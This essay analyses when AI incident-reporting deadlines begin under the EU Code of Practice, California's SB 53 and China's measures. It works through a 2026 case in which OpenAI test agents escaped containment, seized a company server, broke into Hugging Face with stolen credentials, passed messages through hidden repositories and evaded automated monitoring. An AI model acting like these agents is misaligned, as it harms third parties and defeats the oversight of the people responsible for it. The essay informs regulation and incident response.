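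European critics complain instead that the Code narrowed the Act's broad wording. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that a draft of the Code made it largely voluntary for companies to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy. The final Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Mass-produced sexual images are not among them, so a signatory may not have been looking for such images, even though it must report them if they infringe fundamental rights.

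## When the reporting deadline starts to run

All three reporting deadlines run from the day a company learns of an incident, even if the harm occurred earlier. If someone dies in January and a developer first connects the death to its model in June, the developer can still report it on time in June. The rules word the starting point differently, and under each of them the date can be disputed.

### The trigger in each text

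The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) starts the deadline when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". California's SB 53 requires a report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident". The 24-hour deadline for a separate alert starts when the developer discovers that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

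China's measures do not expressly set a start for the reporting deadline, as Latham & Watkins notes. The firm infers from earlier CAC guidance that time probably runs from when the operator becomes aware of the incident. It is unclear whether the operator must also know the incident's grade, since on the majority reading it has to report only incidents that are at least relatively major. Suppose a company discovers a leak of personal information at 9 a.m., and its count of the people affected passes one million at 3 p.m. Its report is due at 1 p.m. if the four hours run from when it discovered the leak, and at 7 p.m. if they run from when it learned that the leak was relatively major.

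The earlier start is safer and probably correct. The measures let an operator send a preliminary report when it can't yet determine the impact, and that option would be of little use if the deadline ran only from when the impact was known. Latham's own reading, that operators must report incidents of every grade, rules out the later start.

The AI Act's "without undue delay", the only time limit for a non-signatory such as Meta, has no stated starting point either.

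### Harm and cause

A developer usually has to learn that harm has occurred and that its model caused it before reporting an incident. In July 2026, Hugging Face knew of the harm but not whose agent had caused it. OpenAI had discovered on 5 July that something had taken administrator control of an internal server that supplied software to its test agents, but it did not know that its agents had gone on to attack Hugging Face.

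The two companies connected these facts on 20 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Neither company could have established the whole chain of events so quickly from its own records.

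The Code requires less proof than this. A signatory must report if it can "establish or suspect with reasonable likelihood" that its model led to the harm. But the time limit refers to awareness of the model's *involvement*, and a model can be involved in an event without causing any harm. If a hospital's computers fail while a model is running on them, the provider may know within an hour that its model was involved but need a week to find out whether the model caused the failure. Read literally, the two-day limit for critical infrastructure could expire before the provider had any reason to suspect its model, and so before it had a duty to report. The sensible reading is that the time limit starts to run once the provider reasonably suspects a link between its model and the harm.

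SB 53 does not set a level of suspicion that starts the deadline. Three of its four categories define the incident to include the harm, so a developer has arguably not discovered a critical safety incident until it knows that someone was hurt and that the theft, loss of control or other listed event was responsible. On that reading, a company with a strong suspicion could wait for confirmation. A court might disagree, since courts are supposed to interpret the act broadly, but none has ruled on the question.

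A developer has even more control over the date in the deception category, because it must assess how far the deception raises catastrophic risk. If an incident counts as discovered only once that assessment is complete, a company that spends three months on it has three months and 15 days to report.

In China, the deadline starts to run once the operator knows about the harm, so it can pass before anyone realizes that an AI model was involved.

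### Direct and indirect causes

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which concerns high-risk systems, gives the most detailed official account of causation under the AI Act. Under the draft, an incident causes harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Indirect causes count too. If software misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on the result to make a wrong diagnosis that injures the patient, the software has indirectly caused the injury.

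The Hugging Face attack would easily meet the same test. The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software and credentials that customers had carelessly left public, but the break-in would not have happened without the agents. A suicide after conversations with a chatbot is a harder case. The phrase "in its concrete form" favors reporting, because a chatbot that affected when or how a person died could meet the test even if the person might have died by suicide anyway.

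The draft limits causation to a system's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It excludes harm from users' own unexpected errors. This limit would probably exclude little for a frontier model, because its intended purposes are very broad. Developers also already plan for criminals using their models to hack, since the Code requires signatories to assess the risk of cyberattacks.

The draft is only an analogy here, because it does not govern systemic-risk models and refers their providers to the Code and the Commission's separate guidelines. The triggers also differ. For high-risk systems, the outer time limit in Article 73, as reproduced by *AI Act Documents*, runs from when the provider "becomes aware of that incident", whereas the Code refers to the model's involvement.

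Organizations that use high-risk systems will have to tell the providers about serious incidents. Under the draft, an organization that gets no answer from the provider within 24 hours takes on the provider's duties. Article 55 does not require anyone to tell a model's provider about an incident.

The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version of its guidance. It published the draft in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected the final text to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance on reporting serious AI incidents*). But at the end of May 2026 the consultation page still offered only the draft (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and no later version is publicly known. The postponement of the high-risk rules, agreed in principle on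 7 May (Mondaq, *EU AI Act*), removed most of the urgency.

The delay matters for the reporting deadline because a company can't tell when it became aware of a serious incident while the terms defining one remain as vague as industry critics found them, according to DLA Piper (2025).

### The Hugging Face dates

The table assumes that the attack was reportable both under the Code, as a serious cybersecurity breach with a five-day deadline, and under SB 53, which has a 15-day deadline. Both assumptions are disputed. Each row counts the deadlines from a different date.

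| Start | What people knew | Due under the Code | Due under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff traced a network alert to test agents and let the test continue | 2 July | 12 July |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that its internal software server was compromised | 10 July | 20 July |
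| 11 July | Agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board, apparently unseen by staff | 16 July | 26 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack but did not know whose model was responsible | 21 July | 31 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI linked a new alert to its hacking tests, but not to Hugging Face | 24 July | 3 August |
| 20 July | The two companies matched their evidence | 25 July | 4 August |

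Nobody could have been aware of the attack on Hugging Face before it began, so the first three dates could start the deadline only if the earlier events were incidents themselves, or if a regulator treated everything from May to July as one incident. On that view, the reports due on 2 and 10 July would have reached the AI Office before the first Hugging Face server disclosed its credentials on 11 July. There is some basis for treating the events together, because on 26 May OpenAI's agents used six exposed Hugging Face user tokens, which work like passwords, and set up a relay on Hugging Face's site to reach the wider internet. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack, and that the activity came from unrelated research work.

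The 11 July date is based on what OpenAI's machines recorded and the 16 July date on what Hugging Face knew, so neither is a convincing date for when OpenAI itself became aware. The earliest plausible date is probably 17 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. By then Hugging Face had announced that an AI agent was responsible, and some OpenAI staff knew that their agents had escaped before. Someone who knew both facts might reasonably have suspected a link.

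The technical report suggests that nobody at OpenAI had connected those facts. Leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise the significance of the agents' message board in early July. Staff also wrote to the victim as a worried customer, which they would have been very unlikely to do if they suspected their own agents. The best-supported start date is therefore 20 July. Whether the deadline ran from then or from 17 July, OpenAI briefed the Commission within five days, by 21 July, which meets the deadline if the briefing counts as a report.

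If Hugging Face, the victim, had been a Chinese company and the damage large enough, China's rules would have given it four hours from discovering the intrusion to report it. The authorities would then have had a report before OpenAI knew of its part in the intrusion. OpenAI's network was also compromised. The company's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, so a four-hour limit that ran from the alert would have expired at 16:03, before OpenAI's responders began to stop the tests at 17:37.

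The start date affects the deadline more than any difference between the three laws does. The 27 June and 20 July start dates in the table are 23 days apart, while the proposal to cut California's limit from 15 days to 48 hours would bring the deadline forward by 13 days. Legislators who want earlier reports may achieve more by defining "discovery" and making an escape reportable in itself than by shortening the limit.

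### Whose knowledge counts

At OpenAI, a research team, on-call staff and incident response leaders knew different things at different times. None of the three regimes specifies whose knowledge counts as the company's.

Older reporting laws offer two models for deciding when an organization knows of an incident. Under US health privacy rules, an organization has discovered a data breach once any member of its workforce, or anyone acting as its agent, knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under EU data protection law, regulators treat an organization as aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, and they allow it a short investigation first. Under the US rule, OpenAI would be treated as knowing what its on-call staff knew on 27 June. The EU rule fits 20 July better as the date OpenAI became aware.

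An engineer's knowledge of the facts should count even if they don't recognize its legal significance. If an engineer sees an agent using another company's passwords, the deadline should start to run, even if the engineer has never heard of Article 55. Otherwise a company could delay its deadlines by not training its engineers. But it would be harsh to start the deadline when an engineer sees one odd line in a log and has no reason to connect it with harm.

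A company should not gain time by leaving alerts unread, even though a monitoring system cannot itself have knowledge in the legal sense. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it. If a company has such a rule, a regulator could fairly hold the company to it and start the reporting period 30 minutes after detection.

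This helps only if the monitoring works. According to Constantin, METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies and made less effort to avoid people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also obtained credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials might be able to suppress the alert that would have started the reporting deadline.

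Outside contractors add another delay. Chinese operators must require their contractors to notify them of incidents promptly, but California has no equivalent rule. If an outside laboratory tested a developer's model and saw it break into a third company's systems, the developer might not have "discovered" the incident until the laboratory told it, and SB 53 would set no deadline for the laboratory to do so.

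### Reasons not to find out

If a reporting deadline starts only when a company learns of an incident, the company has some reason not to look for incidents. When Anthropic searched its records of past tests and found three break-ins, the discovery triggered any reporting duties that applied to them. A competitor with similar break-ins in its logs would face no deadline until it found them.

The EU rules partly counter this by requiring providers to keep track of incidents, so a provider that avoids looking for them may break that duty. Hennis points out that the Code's suggested monitoring methods include watching software repositories, public forums and social media for patterns of use. A provider that did this could have found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. But the methods are optional and concern released models, so they are poorly suited to incidents during testing.

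Legislators could also start the deadline when a company *should* have known about an incident. Companies would then no longer benefit from not knowing, but they would be more careful about admitting mistakes. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Under this rule, that sentence would be evidence that OpenAI reported late, and its lawyers would probably have removed it. A narrower rule might work better, with the deadline starting when a company receives an alert of a kind it has classified as urgent, or a credible report from a victim or outside researcher.

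Companies can also delay a report, without hiding anything, by treating an event as a research finding, as OpenAI did with the wiki. Research papers take months, and researchers don't usually decide whether to notify a regulator. The Code makes no exception for such events, so if a signatory knows that its model was involved in harm, the deadline still runs.

OpenAI acknowledges in its report that agents' behavior does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It is writing rules that will require staff to escalate certain behavior according to its severity, including attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorized coordination between agents and the circumvention of another company's security. Such rules should make labels less important, because staff would have to escalate an escape whatever they called it. They may also put careful companies at a disadvantage,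 because escalation creates an early record of what a company knew, which a company without clear rules would lack. A regulator could correct for this by treating the lack of such rules as an aggravating factor when it sets a fine.

### Speed and accuracy

If a company has to report everything at once, an early report is more likely to be wrong than a later one. The Code and the Chinese measures reduce this problem by allowing an incomplete first report and requiring more information later. SB 53 allows a developer to correct its report but does not require it to add information.

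OpenAI's containment work shows why follow-up reports matter. Staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found another version of the model still in use. An initial report filed under the Code by the 25 July deadline could honestly have described the shutdown as complete. The AI Office would then have received the correction in the next update, due by 22 August. In California the incorrect account could have stayed on file.

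Very short deadlines can slow the response to an incident even when the first report is brief. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created, disabled 311 software repositories that agents had used to pass messages, and blocked two routes agents could use to take over more machines. These responders understood the incident best, and any time they spent answering a lawyer's questions would have delayed this work. A company can reduce the delay by assigning someone else to write to the authorities, but that person still needs facts from the responders.

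Short deadlines also produce more false alarms, especially if suspicion is enough to require a report. If a developer has 40 suspicious events a year and two turn out to be serious, a four-hour limit might produce 40 reports, while a two-week limit might produce two or three. An hour's disagreement about when the deadline started hardly matters when the limit is 15 days, but it can determine whether a report was late when the limit is four hours.

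However, AI agents can act faster than any of these deadlines. Much of the Hugging Face attack took place within 13 hours, according to Constantin, so a report on the fifth day would have come too late to stop it. The agents had also broken into a customer's software on the cloud service Modal and used an account on another company's storage service, so the report might still have prompted similar companies to look for the same methods.

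A sensible compromise would be to require a notice within a day or two, stating only who the victim is, which model was involved and whether the danger continues, and then a fuller report. If California adopts the proposed 48-hour limit, it should also require the fuller report, because the state would learn very little about the cause from a form as short as the present one.

### Proof of the date

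An authority that suspects a late report has to establish when the company knew, and the report itself may not show this. The Code's nine report items include the dates of the incident but not the date the signatory learned of its model's involvement. The Cal OES form covers the date of the incident but not the date of discovery. Reports in China do cover when the incident came to light.

The most useful evidence is the trail that an alert leaves inside the company:

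- the time of the alert and the time a person first opened it
- the on-call staff's notes, including any decision to let a test continue
- the time at which staff declared an incident, which OpenAI gives as 19:50 UTC on 5 July for the compromise of its server
- messages to the victim or to other companies
- the record of who decided whether the event was reportable, and on what facts

These records need to be kept where agents that falsify logs cannot reach them. Staff can also destroy evidence by accident when they repair a system. Under the draft guidance on high-risk systems, changing log files or disabling monitoring tools counts as an alteration that may require notifying the authorities in advance. OpenAI preserved the stored data when it took its compromised server offline on 5 July, which is probably why it can now date the agents' first unauthorized file to 20 April.

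Constantin reports that Delangue of Hugging Face wants the law to require companies to publish traces of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Such traces would help to date the harm, but an investigator would still need the internal messages to establish when an employee first read the traces. Axios reports that Alabama has issued a subpoena and that other states have requested the preservation of documents, which might secure those messages.

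Legal privilege may keep some of the evidence out of reach. OpenAI writes that outside experts, including CrowdStrike, assisted its lawyers in the investigation, and American companies often argue that such work is confidential. Courts sometimes reject this argument. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although the bank's outside lawyers had helped commission it. Regulators could avoid much of this dispute by adding two fields to their forms, for the time of the first alert and the time the company first suspected its own model. A false answer would then be a violation that is easier to prove than a late report.
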